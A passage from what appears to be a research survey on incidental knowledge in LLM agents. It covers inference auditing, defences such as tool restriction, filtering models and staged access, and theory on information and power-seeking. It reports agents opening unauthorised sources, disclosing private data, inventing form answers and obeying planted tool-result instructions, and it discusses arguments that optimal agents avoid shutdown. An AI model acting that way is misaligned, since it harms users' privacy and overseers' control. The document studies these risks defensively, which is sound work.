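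These results concern what a reader can infer from an agent's messages, but an auditor would also have to work out what the agent can infer from the messages it receives.

Rules can handle some deductions that involve no arithmetic. In an example from Ashby and colleagues, a technology company's database records which employees work on which projects and which projects use critical technologies. Anyone who can see both can work out who handles a critical technology. An auditor could write this as a rule:

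$$\text{works on}(e, p) \;\text{ and }\; \text{uses}(p, t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{handles}(e, t)$$

Here $e$ is an employee, $p$ a project and $t$ a technology. The auditor applies all its rules to the log, adds the facts they yield, and repeats until they yield nothing new. It then checks whether any result is on the list of protected facts.

Ashby and colleagues also describe weaker inferences, which would arise in the dean's office too. If a folder called "Hearings" contains files only on staff who face disciplinary action, a file on Hayes proves that he faces it. If the folder might also hold files on witnesses, the same conclusion needs an extra assumption. And if Baker is away every Tuesday and claims expenses for hospital parking, he is probably having treatment, though he could be visiting a relative. For inferences like this last one, someone has to decide how probable a conclusion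 must be before the auditor treats it as disclosed.

Fixed rules are easy to check, but someone has to write them. A language model can make inferences that nobody wrote a rule for, though it may also miss some or make ones the evidence doesn't support. An auditor could combine methods, using algebra for totals, rules for known relationships and a language model for everything else. Only the algebra gives a guarantee, and only if its equations are complete.

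### What the agent already knows

An auditor could write a short statement of a clerk's prior knowledge, $K$, but the same statement for a language model would be impossibly long. GPT-4 could interpret the remark about a hook turn because it had learned about Melbourne's roads in training, and no log of the conversation would contain that knowledge.

Models also differ in how much they can infer from the same evidence. Ko and colleagues gave agents 1,000 anonymous film-rating histories and a few ratings from one person, with some of the scores and dates slightly wrong, and asked them to find that person's history. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right history 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 found it 53% of the time. With eight, both succeeded at least 97% of the time. An auditor that used Claude 4.5 to estimate what can be inferred from sparse evidence would therefore underestimate what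 GPT-5 could infer.

A developer can measure part of a model's prior knowledge by asking it about the protected facts before the task begins. If the agent can already name the college's highest-paid professor from a public salary list, the auditor should not count that as something it learned during the task. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, and the test would cover only the facts the developer asked about.

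### Data that changes

The auditor's equations have to allow for a payroll that changes from month to month. Suppose the three salaries in the statistics department total 60 in June and 62 in July. If the auditor uses one unknown for each person, the equations contradict each other. It can avoid this by treating July's salaries as three new unknowns, but then the two totals don't determine any salary exactly.

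Now suppose the agent reads a staff notice saying that Flynn was the only person in the department to get a raise. With $E$, $F$ and $J$ for the June salaries of Engel, Flynn and Jones, and $E'$, $F'$ and $J'$ for July's, the auditor should add $E' = E$ and $J' = J$. The totals then give

$$F' - F = 62 - 60 = 2$$

so the agent can deduce the size of Flynn's raise. To detect this, the auditor must log what stayed the same as well as what changed.

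Wu's gateway runs each task on one frozen copy of the data. But a new task on the next month's copy starts with an empty count, and the gateway doesn't link the two tasks. An agent that kept June's report could compare it with July's without exceeding either task's limits.

### Memory between sessions

The same problem arises whenever an agent has a memory, even if the data never changes. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 288 invented cases in which a secret can be inferred from several sessions together but not from any single one. In one case, the agent learns in an early session that "Wickerway Circuit" is a neighbourhood centre's repayment schedule for people behind on their rent. Later sessions link a woman called Mara to that name through a series of payments and give the date of the next one. The agent then has to write to her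 letting office about changing a payment date, which it can do without mentioning arrears.

The researchers tested six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret, including the service, place and date. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model received all earlier conversations in full and zero when it received none.

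Links between records mattered as much as their contents. One test on 207 cases replaced the names and codes that linked records but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure from the full history fell from 25.6% to 8.7%. An auditor that checked only whether sensitive values were present would have scored the two versions the same.

An agent's memory may also contain its own guesses. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) simulated a support agent's conversations with a user who had 24 personal attributes. The record of their conversations revealed more of these attributes when the agent consulted its memory than when it had none, and the gap widened over successive sessions. Agents often treated an earlier guess as settled, and users confirmed it or didn't correct it. An auditor should therefore record where each statement came from. If the agent wrote "Baker is probably ill" in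 its notes and read it back a week later, the note is not new evidence that Baker is ill.

To catch deductions that draw on several sessions, the auditor has to keep the log for as long as the agent keeps its memory. The log then becomes sensitive itself, because it holds everything the agent has ever received.

### Several agents

An auditor that keeps a separate log for each agent misses what agents learn by pooling their results. The safest approach is to treat all the agents as one questioner. But if one agent had the total for female professors, the auditor would refuse another agent the total for those in mathematics and statistics, even if the two never communicated. A compromise is to merge the logs of agents that can exchange messages or read the same files. Wu's gateway merges a task's log with those of its subtasks but not with those of separately approved tasks, so two approvals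 double what the agents can collect.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tested a shared log, using language models instead of algebra. The researchers gave the adversary a correct plan for questioning the agents. The 119 scenarios included innocent questions that also required combining several agents' answers.

| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Innocent questions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
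| Each agent reasons about its own reply | 31% to 39% for two of the models | 64% to 76% |
| Each agent also considers what the questioner may be trying to learn | 89% to 97% | 53% to 62% |
| Agents share their histories, and any one of them can block a reply | 86% to 90% | 66% to 70% |

When the agents shared their histories, they blocked most sensitive combinations and refused fewer innocent ones than the second defence did. They still missed at least one sensitive question in ten. The adversary in these tests was deliberate, but an agent preparing a report gives no sign of bad intent, so a defence that depends on guessing the questioner's aim may work less well against accidental combinations.

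When agents belong to different customers, the auditor may not know which of them are cooperating. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) proposes a way for an outsider to verify a limit on what cooperating accounts can jointly learn from a document search service, without seeing the service's index. The method includes estimating how many accounts are cooperating from the service's log.

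### Secrets nobody listed

An auditor that protects only salaries and medical records will let the payroll system's setup note through. Adding "anything useful to an attacker" to the list of protected facts wouldn't help much, because the auditor would still need to know which facts those are.

Ashby and colleagues encountered this difficulty with government secrets. An intelligence agency may treat each entry in its telephone book as harmless but classify the whole book. They point out that it is hard to tell what the classification protects. It could be the number of staff, the size of a particular office or the names of people with special skills, and each would need a different rule. In another example, a report that one network circuit has failed isn't sensitive, but an adversary could use a list of every failed circuit to find where one more failure would bring the network down. A maintenance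 agent might assemble that list as part of its job.

When an agent has memory, the information it stores may become secret only after the auditor has made its decision. Yang and colleagues note that an agent may store a date or a code before the records that make it sensitive are written. An administrator can add newly recognised secrets to the list and have the auditor search the old log for them, but this can't prevent disclosures that have already happened.

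### What the agent could learn and what it did learn

An auditor can use the transcript to estimate what an agent could have learned. Questioning the agent, as Zhang and colleagues did with its tools switched off, can reveal some of what it did learn, which may not match the estimate from the transcript.

| | The agent gives the salary when asked | The agent doesn't give it |
|---|---|---|
| The salary follows from the log | It worked the salary out earlier, or only when asked | It never worked the salary out, or it is withholding it |
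| The salary doesn't follow from the log | It guessed, or it had a source that the log missed | There is no sign that it knows |

Questioning an agent about what it learned during a task can lead it to work out something it didn't know before. For example, an agent might hold the totals 87 and 72 for a week without comparing them, then subtract one from the other because someone asks what Dodd earns. An auditor should therefore question a copy of the agent and discard the copy afterwards. If the agent's reasoning is available, the auditor can also check whether it did the subtraction before the question was asked.

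It is also hard to tell what a model has inferred when it doesn't disclose a secret. With one of the memory systems Yang and colleagues tested, the service, place and date reached the model in every trial, but it disclosed the whole secret in only 13.9% of cases. In the other cases, the model may have failed to connect the facts, or it may have connected them and followed the instruction not to disclose private matters. Zhang and colleagues describe their questioning as a stress test.

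For exact totals, the calculation from the log gives a true upper limit on what the agent could deduce from them, provided that the equations include everything else the agent knows. For text, a deduction model gives only an estimate, because it may miss an inference that the agent would make or guess correctly without evidence. *InferPriv*'s comparison suggests a way to correct for guessing. The tester runs the deduction model on the full transcript and again on a version without the tool results, then counts only the facts it gets right in the first run but not the second. No similar correction exists for inferences that the deduction model misses, so a low score is weak evidence that an agent learned little.

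## Giving the agent less to see

An auditor has to work out the consequences of everything an agent reads. That work would have been unnecessary if the office agent had never received the payroll system's setup note. A developer can limit in advance what the agent can reach, or put a filter between the agent and the data. Both methods require somebody to judge what the task needs before the agent has finished it.

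### Earlier proposals

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for secure computer systems. One was least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its job requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should apply these principles to agents.

European law has a similar rule for personal data, called data minimisation. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit the personal data they process to what is necessary for their purpose. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, companies weaken such rules by defining their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", and by getting users to click through consent requests. An agent's task could supply a narrower purpose, but the rule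 would still do little about the setup note.

Standards for agents are still being written. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a standards initiative for agents and asked for public comment on their security and privacy risks, according to *GapLeak* (Cheong, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

Other researchers have proposed restricting what a far more capable AI knows about the world in general. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called limiting an AI's abilities or its access to information "stunting". A summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists it as one of four ways to limit an AI's capabilities, along with boxing, incentives and tripwires. It is difficult to choose how much to stunt a system, because too much makes it useless and too little may leave it able to improve itself beyond anyone's control.

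*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) gives a more detailed plan. Developers would first use AI to produce the most compact system that could still learn, which would strip out facts that learning doesn't require. They would then control what they taught it, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. Finally, they would start each task from the same saved state, so that nothing the system learned from one task carried over to the next.

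Drexler argues that some omissions are secure because the missing facts can't be deduced. For example, nobody can work out Chinese vocabulary without some information about Chinese. But he warns that how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". Current agents, by contrast, use models that have already learned from enormous amounts of text, but a developer can still control what they see during a task.

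### Tools that return less

The simplest way to limit what an agent sees is to give it narrower tools. A database administrator can create a view, a saved query that works like a table but contains only chosen rows and columns. For the budget report, the office agent would send a department's name and receive that department's salary total. A file tool could open last year's report and nothing else. The agent would then have no way to read the setup note, and no model would have to judge during the run whether the note was relevant.

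However, a view works only for the tasks its designer expected. If the dean asks for pay broken down by sex, a view that accepts only department names can't provide it.

Software can instead choose the agent's tools separately for each task. Zhang, Su and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. A language model predicted which tools the agent would need for each request, and the software removed the rest. Agents running on GPT-4o completed 71.2% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 83.8% when they had every tool. Completion fell from 95.2% to 76.2% for messaging tasks but stayed at 75% for travel tasks. The researchers blame the loss on removing whole tools, which also removes their harmless uses.

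### A second model as a filter

A filter can select individual facts for an agent to see. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) splits an assistant into two language models. The first receives the user's task and all the user's data, and returns only the data it classifies as appropriate for the task. The second receives only that data and talks to the outside party. The first model finishes before the conversation begins, so nothing the outside party writes can influence which data it selects.

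The researchers invented 20 users, each with 26 items of personal information, and gave the assistant eight tasks, such as booking a table or answering a recruiter. They then asked it for each item. The utility score is the share of appropriate questions it answered correctly, and the privacy score is the share of private items it didn't reveal. These are the results for Gemini Ultra, one of the 2024 models they tested.

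| Questioner | Design | Utility (%) | Privacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | One model with all the data | 91.6 | 88.5 |
| Asks directly | Filter and second model | 83.9 | 96.8 |
| Invents a pretext | One model with all the data | 98.0 | 33.1 |
| Invents a pretext | Filter and second model | 90.3 | 93.2 |

The filter reduced utility by about eight percentage points in both cases. It helped most against a dishonest questioner, because the second model couldn't reveal data it had never received.

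The privacy score measures what the assistant told others. The filter kept private items from the second model 89.6% of the time on average, which is the more relevant figure for incidental knowledge. That figure depends heavily on how the user describes the task. When the description gave only the general area, such as "recommendations", and didn't mention that the user wanted a film for the evening, the average fell to 56.9%. The figure for the film task fell from 94.3% to 34.8%, while the figure for the doctor's appointment stayed at 100%.

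Withholding an item also doesn't prevent the second model from deducing it. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that an email address can reveal the user's name or gender. And the filter has to read everything, so the design moves the surplus knowledge to another model instead of eliminating it. That is still an improvement if the filter has no other tools, doesn't communicate with anyone outside and keeps nothing afterwards.

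Zhang, Su and colleagues designed AgentSandbox, which adds more layers. A permanent agent holds the user's long-term profile. For each task, a filter passes the necessary facts to a temporary agent, which deals with outside services. Another component checks messages in both directions, and a second filter checks the temporary agent's results before the permanent agent receives them.

This system completed an average of 82.0% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 83.8% for an unprotected agent. The difference is too small to mean much, since a single travel task changes the average by 1.25 points. The system also reduced the success rate of malicious instructions planted in tool results from 44.4% to 4.3%. These results are encouraging for security, but the test didn't measure how much either agent learned beyond its task.

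### Scoring what is on the screen

An agent that operates a computer through its screen receives a lot of information its task doesn't require. While it answers an email, the screen may also show other messages, open documents and pop-up notifications. The agent's software often sends all of this to a model on a remote server.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, put a small model on the user's own device to reduce the screen's contents first. The input is the task and an accessibility tree, a structured description of every button, heading and piece of text on the screen. The model gives each element two scores from 0 to 10, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is to the task. With $n$ for necessity and $s$ for sensitivity, the rule is

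$$\text{action} = \begin{cases}\text{remove} & \text{if } n < 1\\ \text{replace with a placeholder} & \text{if } n \ge 1 \text{ and } s \ge 5\\ \text{keep} & \text{if } n \ge 1 \text{ and } s < 5\end{cases}$$

Suppose the office agent is filling in an emergency contact form for Baker. With invented scores, the rule would work like this.

| Screen element | Sensitivity | Necessity | What the remote model gets |
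|---|---|---|---|
| The form's "Submit" button | 0 | 10 | The button |
| Baker's home telephone number | 7 | 10 | A placeholder |
| A pop-up with the dean's login code | 10 | 0 | Nothing |
| The page's copyright notice | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The researchers trained and tested the model on pages from a simulated shop, discussion site and email service, to which they had added login codes, password prompts and notifications. In 662 test cases, it passed on about 12% of screen elements. It let through 10.1% of the irrelevant sensitive material on the full screen, weighted by sensitivity and length. Seven general-purpose models that followed written scoring instructions let through 19.4% to 31.2%, and the largest of them, Llama 3.3 70B, let through the most.

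The filtered screens kept 94.9% of the elements that mattered most to the task and 99.3% of the important buttons and other controls. These figures don't measure how often the agent completes tasks, and even small losses can matter over many steps. If each of 100 steps depended on one control, and the filter had an independent 99.3% chance of keeping each control, it would keep all 100 in only about half of runs. The real failure rate could be lower because an agent can sometimes find another way to do a step.

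The figures also count an element as preserved when a placeholder has replaced its value. A placeholder is enough for an agent that only needs to know where a telephone number goes, provided software on the user's device fills in the number, but not for an agent that has to check whether the number is correct. Yu and colleagues treat each screen separately and don't account for what an agent could piece together from many of them.

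### Rewriting what the agent passes on

*ToolMinimize*, the software that replaced a cancer hospital's address with "New York, NY", instead rewrites the agent's proposed tool call to contain less personal information. It can delete an optional item, make an item more general, replace it with an invented value or shorten it, for example by rounding map coordinates.

Li and Xu ran it on 307 calls from three models. It reduced the calls' privacy cost, the sensitivity score described earlier, by 81.2% to 92.0%. Every rewritten call still had the fields and format its tool required, but when they ran 20 tasks against simulated services, only 16 produced an equivalent result. The other four were map requests from which the software had removed an address the map service needed. The reductions also cover only information the software detected, since anything it missed went through unchanged.

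This rewriting protects the user from the companies that run the tools. It doesn't reduce what the agent knows, because the agent has the information before it writes the call, but it can limit what a second agent learns. In 15 cases where one agent handed part of a job to another, the rewriting reduced the average privacy cost from 12.6 to zero. If the office agent asked another agent to lay out the budget report, it could send the department totals without the rest of its context.

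### Starting each task afresh

A developer can also delete an agent's context and notes when the task ends and keep only the finished work. AgentSandbox does this by discarding the temporary agent. The researchers tested the system as a whole, so their results don't show how much the deletion contributed. In Yang and colleagues' memory experiment, the model never disclosed a whole secret when it had no history, which gives some idea of what deletion can achieve.

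Deletion can't undo anything the agent did with the information during the task. It may also lead the agent to collect more later. If the office agent forgets where it found last year's layout, next month it will search the folder again and may reopen the setup note. Saving only the report's location would help it avoid that. Drexler suggested a similar compromise for an AI that designs machines. The designing components would start each job afresh, but a separate component would store successful designs in a catalogue they could consult.

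### When a needed fact is missing

An agent given too little information may look for the rest elsewhere. Cheong and colleagues tested this by having agents fill in forms for a job application, a product return, a trip and a medical visit. The user's summary lacked one item the form required, which the agent could find in sources the user had not authorised, such as an account's order history or a folder of medical documents. The researchers tested three agent programs with several models each, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and ran each combination ten times. The forms belonged to an adversarial website, so the results don't estimate how much agents disclose on ordinary websites.

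In completed forms, the average score for unauthorised information about the user was 36.2%. This score reflects both how many of the listed kinds of sensitive information the agents submitted and how serious they were. The agents also submitted 38.6% of the listed details about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions.

The researchers reran one of the agent programs with a complete summary to isolate the effect of the missing item. In the product return, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 2% of the unauthorised sources with the complete summary and 12% with the incomplete one, and its disclosure score rose from zero to 58.1%. On the medical form, the share of these sources that GPT-5.4 opened rose from 16.7% to 58.3% when the summary was incomplete.

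The other two forms gave different results. On the job application, three models invented an email address every time, so they disclosed nothing unauthorised but submitted a false answer. On the trip form, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. When an item was missing, they concentrated on finishing the form and left the optional fields blank. The paper calls the missing item the main cause of disclosure, which fits the return and the medical form better than these two.

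Cheong and colleagues then tried two sets of least-privilege instructions.

| Instructions to the agent | Tasks completed (%) | Completed with no unauthorised disclosure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 or 52.8 | 10.3 |
| Avoid sensitive sources unless necessary | 38.3 | 20.8 |
| Use only the listed sources and leave missing items blank | 29.8 | 23.3 |

The paper gives both figures for completed tasks without instructions, and completion was lower than either figure with the instructions. The test's design seems to cause part of the drop, because an agent that obeyed the strict instructions would leave a required item blank. On the travel form, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 entered text such as "N/A" in required fields, and none of their forms passed.

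The strict instructions protected privacy better than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction states that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks, but that figure is the share of all runs that either failed or disclosed something. By the figures in the table, about 78% of completed tasks involved no unauthorised disclosure.

The instructions did less to limit what the agents learned. On the medical form, the strict version ended unauthorised disclosure, but agents kept opening sensitive sources.

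The researchers' own remedy has the same limitation. Just before the agent submits a form, a separate model compares each field with the user's summary and clears any optional field that the summary doesn't support. In tests with three models, this reduced the disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2% and the figure for other people's details from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task completion stayed at 65.0%, because the check never changes required fields. For the same reason, it let through an unauthorised employer's name and job title that GPT-5.4 wrote in a required field.

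By then, the agent has already read the unauthorised sources. Cheong and colleagues object to asking a person to approve the finished form for the same reason, and recommend that human oversight cover which sources the agent opens.

The agents could reach all these sources, even when their instructions ruled them out. A narrower tool would prevent that, but the form would still require the missing item. Judging by the job application, some agents would then make something up. Restricting an agent's access therefore works better if the agent also has a legitimate way to get what it needs.

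### Asking for more along the way

The user in these tests left out an item that a careful person might have included. Often, though, nobody could know in advance what the agent would need. In the *OSWorld 2.0* expense claim, the employee number and cost centre turned out to be only in an earlier report. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* lists this as an open problem: how to give an agent minimal privileges, without burdening the user, when the agent's data needs are unknown at the start.

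With staged access, the agent starts with a small set of information and asks for more as needed. AirGapAgent includes a version of this called request escalation. If a doctor's office asks about the patient's habits and the filter has withheld them, the assistant can ask the user for them. If the user agrees, the assistant receives only that item. In AgentSandbox, the agent may have to get an explicit justification from the user before the filter releases something that looks risky.

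For the budget report, the office agent might start with the three department totals and last year's report. In last year's report, it finds a line for average pay, which requires the number of employees in each department. It asks for those three counts and cites that line as the reason. The dean can approve the counts without giving the agent access to the payroll database or the rest of the folder.

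Whether to provide an item at the start or wait for a request depends on how likely the agent is to need it. Let $p$ be that probability, $h$ the harm if the agent receives the item unnecessarily, and $r$ the cost of interrupting someone to ask. Providing it at the start has an expected cost of $(1-p)h$, and waiting has an expected cost of $pr$. Providing it is better when

$$p > \frac{h}{h+r}$$

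If an unnecessary look at the setup note would be 50 times as bad as an interruption, the dean should provide the note at the start only if the agent is more than 98% likely to need it. An unnecessary look at the staff directory might be only half as bad as an interruption, so a one in three chance that the agent will need the directory would be enough.

This calculation assumes that the agent notices what it lacks, asks for it and gets an answer. In Biéchy and colleagues' tests, agents opened confidential sources much more often when the user was unavailable. An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask, so it needs a rule for that case, such as finishing the rest of the report and noting what is missing.

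Frequent requests may also lead people to approve without thinking. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* describes how consent notices on websites have conditioned people to do this, and an agent that asks permission twenty times in a morning could do the same. A model could approve routine requests and leave unusual ones to a person, though it would make some of the same mistakes as the filters.

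The stated reason helps only if somebody can check it. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any request, and the dean may have to read a file to know whether it is necessary. Requests for a single named item are easier to judge than requests for a folder, because the dean can compare the item with a specific line of the report. If the dean refuses because of what the file contains, the agent can learn something about the contents from the refusal.

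Someone who approves requests one at a time can also miss what the answers reveal together. The dean might approve the two totals for female professors on different days without noticing that the pair reveals Dodd's salary.

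## When incidental knowledge gives an agent power

If the office agent learned Dodd's salary, Dodd would lose some privacy, but the agent could do little more than before. The password in the payroll system's setup note, however, might let it read, change or delete any record in the database. Knowledge like that can increase an agent's power to achieve a wide range of goals. The general argument for this begins with a theorem about the value of information to a decision-maker.

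### The value of free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse by taking free information into account. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. Suppose the world may be in any of several states $K_i$, and $U(A_j, K_i)$ measures how well act $A_j$ turns out in state $K_i$. Someone who decides immediately picks the act with the best average result, which is worth

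$$\max_j \sum_i \Pr(K_i)\,U(A_j, K_i)$$

Someone who waits for a piece of information $e_k$ can pick the best act for each thing they might learn. Waiting is worth

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i \Pr(e_k \mid K_i)\Pr(K_i)\,U(A_j, K_i)$$

If this person ignored the information and chose the same act every time, waiting would be worth exactly as much as deciding immediately. Choosing separately for each $e_k$ is worth at least that much, and the difference is the value of information.

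Suppose the office agent has to recover a lost report that is equally likely to be on any of three backup servers, and it can send only one request. If it guesses, its chance of success is 1/3. A file that identifies the right server raises that chance to 1, a gain of 2/3. A file that only rules out one wrong server raises it to 1/2, a gain of 1/6.

Information can also be worth nothing. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that one server is the right one and gives each of the other two a 10% chance. It finds a note that names the right server 60% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. If the note names one of the unlikely servers, the agent's first choice is still the best, at 67% against 25%. The agent would send the same request whichever server the note named, so reading it doesn't improve its chances.

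### Sources that help with every decision

Good's theorem compares having information with not having it, while Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares one source of information with another. One source is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense if, in every decision problem, someone with the first can achieve any expected result that someone with the second could.

One way to make a source less informative is to garble it, by deleting parts of it or altering them at random without using any further knowledge of the truth. Blackwell proved that a source is always at least as useful as a garbled version of itself. He also proved the converse, that if one source is at least as useful as another for every decision, then garbling the first can produce the second. He proved this for problems with two possible states of the world, and extended it to more states in 1953.

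Several of the defences described earlier are forms of garbling. If software blacks out the password in the setup note, rounds a salary total or adds random noise to it, an ideal agent can't do better with the altered version than with the original, whatever its goal, but it may do equally well. For example, blacking out the server addresses would achieve little if the agent could find them in the staff directory.

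A summary that the agent writes from its transcript is also a garbled version of that transcript, so an ideal agent would always prefer the full text. A real model may work better from the summary, because it can overlook details in a long document.

Blackwell's ordering can't rank many pairs of sources. The complete payroll is more useful than the password for deciding who deserves a raise, but the password is more useful for getting into the server, so neither is a garbled version of the other. Which one gives an agent more power depends on how much weight we give to different goals.

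### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as an average over many goals. They describe an environment as a set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another. A goal, $R$, assigns a reward to each state. The agent's power in state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

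Here $V_R^*$ is the total reward that an agent with goal $R$ can expect if it acts optimally, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over goals. The formula leaves out the reward for the agent's current state because the agent can't affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can stay or move permanently to another state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. An agent with nine states to choose from has a power of 9/10.

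Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, and often to avoid being shut down. The proof works by swapping rewards between states. For every goal that favours the branch with fewer options, a swap produces a goal that favours the branch with more.

This definition, applied directly, doesn't account for incidental knowledge. $V_R^*$ is the value of the best possible plan, and the best plan at a login page includes typing the right password. An agent that doesn't know the password would therefore have the same power as one that does. Turner and colleagues leave partially observable environments to future work.

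The definition can be extended by comparing only the plans that an agent could carry out with what it knows. The power that a piece of information adds is then the average value of that information across goals:

$$\Delta P = \sum_g w_g\,\bigl[V_g(\text{with the information}) - V_g(\text{without it})\bigr]$$

The weights $w_g$ state how much each goal counts, and they add up to 1. By Good's theorem, no term in the sum is negative if the information is free and the agent is ideal. In the backup example, suppose 30% of goals depend on the lost report and the other 70% don't. Learning which server has it adds

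$$0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.2$$

The result depends heavily on the weights. If only 3% of goals depended on the report, the gain would be 0.02. Turner and colleagues note that their measure also depends on the weights. For example, if the only goal under consideration rewards being shut down, an agent has the most power when it is shut down.

### Power without weights

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares power by what an agent could bring about, which avoids choosing weights. In his framework, a position is a point in a tree of choices and chance events, and it offers the agent a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and others too.

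Before the office agent knows which server holds the lost report, it can set its chance of recovering the report anywhere from zero to 1/3. It gets the values in between by deciding at random whether to try. Once it knows the right server, it can choose any chance from zero to 1, so it has gained power in Tarsney's sense.

One argument is that free information can never reduce an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it. The argument is closely related to Good's theorem, but it doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

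Tarsney then models an agent with unknown goals as one that maximises its expected utility and whose goals come from a random process that favours no outcome over another. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the position with the larger set of lotteries. It isn't certain to, because the larger set doesn't help with every goal. For example, an agent that wanted the report to stay lost could already leave it where it was.

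If a larger set of options extends a smaller one in every direction, an agent with almost any goal benefits from having the larger set and will accept some loss or risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money and computing power come close to expanding an agent's options in this way. A password to an account that controls many other systems might too, but a password to a single printer would not.

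But he also proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every pair of positions. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8.3% each.

| Agent's goal | Chance of success if it can rule out one outcome | Chance of success if it can favour one outcome |
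|---|---|---|
| Avoid one disastrous outcome | 100% | 91.7% |
| Reach one particular outcome | 11.1% | 25% |

An agent that would accept almost any outcome except a disaster prefers to rule out the disaster, while an agent that wants one specific outcome prefers to make that outcome more likely. Knowledge can help with either aim. Knowing where a backup is stored helps an agent protect its work against loss, and knowing a supplier's prices helps it get a particular deal. Which knowledge gives an agent more power depends on what kinds of goals agents tend to have.

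### Costs, reactions and missing tools

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the standard view that apparent exceptions to Good's principle involve a hidden drawback to learning. For an agent, that drawback is the steps, tokens and attention that learning usually takes up. If searching the whole shared folder lowered its average chance of finishing by 0.25, a gain of 0.2 from what it found would not justify the search.

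Good's theorem also assumes that finding something out doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When they need it later, he says he is sure it is dry because he has already lit it. In the dean's office, opening the setup note might leave an entry in a log. If an administrator saw the entry, changed the password and closed the folder, the agent would have less power than before it looked.

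Other people's reactions can make knowledge harmful even if nobody takes anything away. Suppose either Baker or Hayes has won a $10,000 bonus, with even odds, and both would rather share it than gamble. While neither knows who won, they can agree to split it. Now suppose Baker's assistant comes across the decision in a shared folder and tells Baker, and Hayes learns that Baker knows. Hayes should refuse to share, because Baker would offer only if Hayes had won. They can no longer agree to split the bonus, so Baker is left with the gamble he wanted to avoid. He would have been better off if the assistant hadn't looked and everyone knew it hadn't.

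Philosophers have also questioned the theorem itself. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under the plausible existing theories of how people should decide when their beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities, the theorem doesn't extend to such people. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false. They think the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that gathering information is rational only when it lets you do that.

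Skyrms gives a case where the theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what choosing it would be evidence of. In Newcomb's problem, a closed box contains $1,000,000 only if a fairly reliable predictor expected you to take it alone and leave another $1,000 on the table. An evidential decision-maker takes only the closed box but would refuse a free look inside, because after looking they would take everything, and people who take everything usually find the box empty.

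A more practical weakness is that knowledge is often useful only in combination with something else. If the payroll server accepts logins only from a network that the office agent can't reach, the password alone adds nothing to the agent's power. Neither would a connection to that network alone, but the two together may give the agent full access. An auditor that measured each item separately would miss this, just as checking salary totals separately misses a tracker. The agent can also acquire the two at different times and in either order. If it saves the password in its notes, the password becomes useful when a later task connects the agent to that network.

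### From ideal agents to trained ones

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his simplest results are elementary. He replies that they still imply that an agent may take risks to gain power and that goals such as survival and gathering information count as ways of getting it.

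Predicting what a particular AI agent will do is harder. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think that real agents' goals resemble random ones. Training might make them dislike seeking power, or give them goals for which extra power would be harmless. He expects the theory to predict more if an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, and less in a world like the present one, where grabbing power is risky and means giving up other things.

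*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) brought the theory somewhat closer to real systems by extending it beyond agents that act optimally. The extended results cover many ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can redirect the system towards different outcomes, as is true of many useful training methods. But the results concern what happens across most settings, and developers choose their settings deliberately. A language model may also fail to identify a password as useful, or identify it as useful and still not use it.

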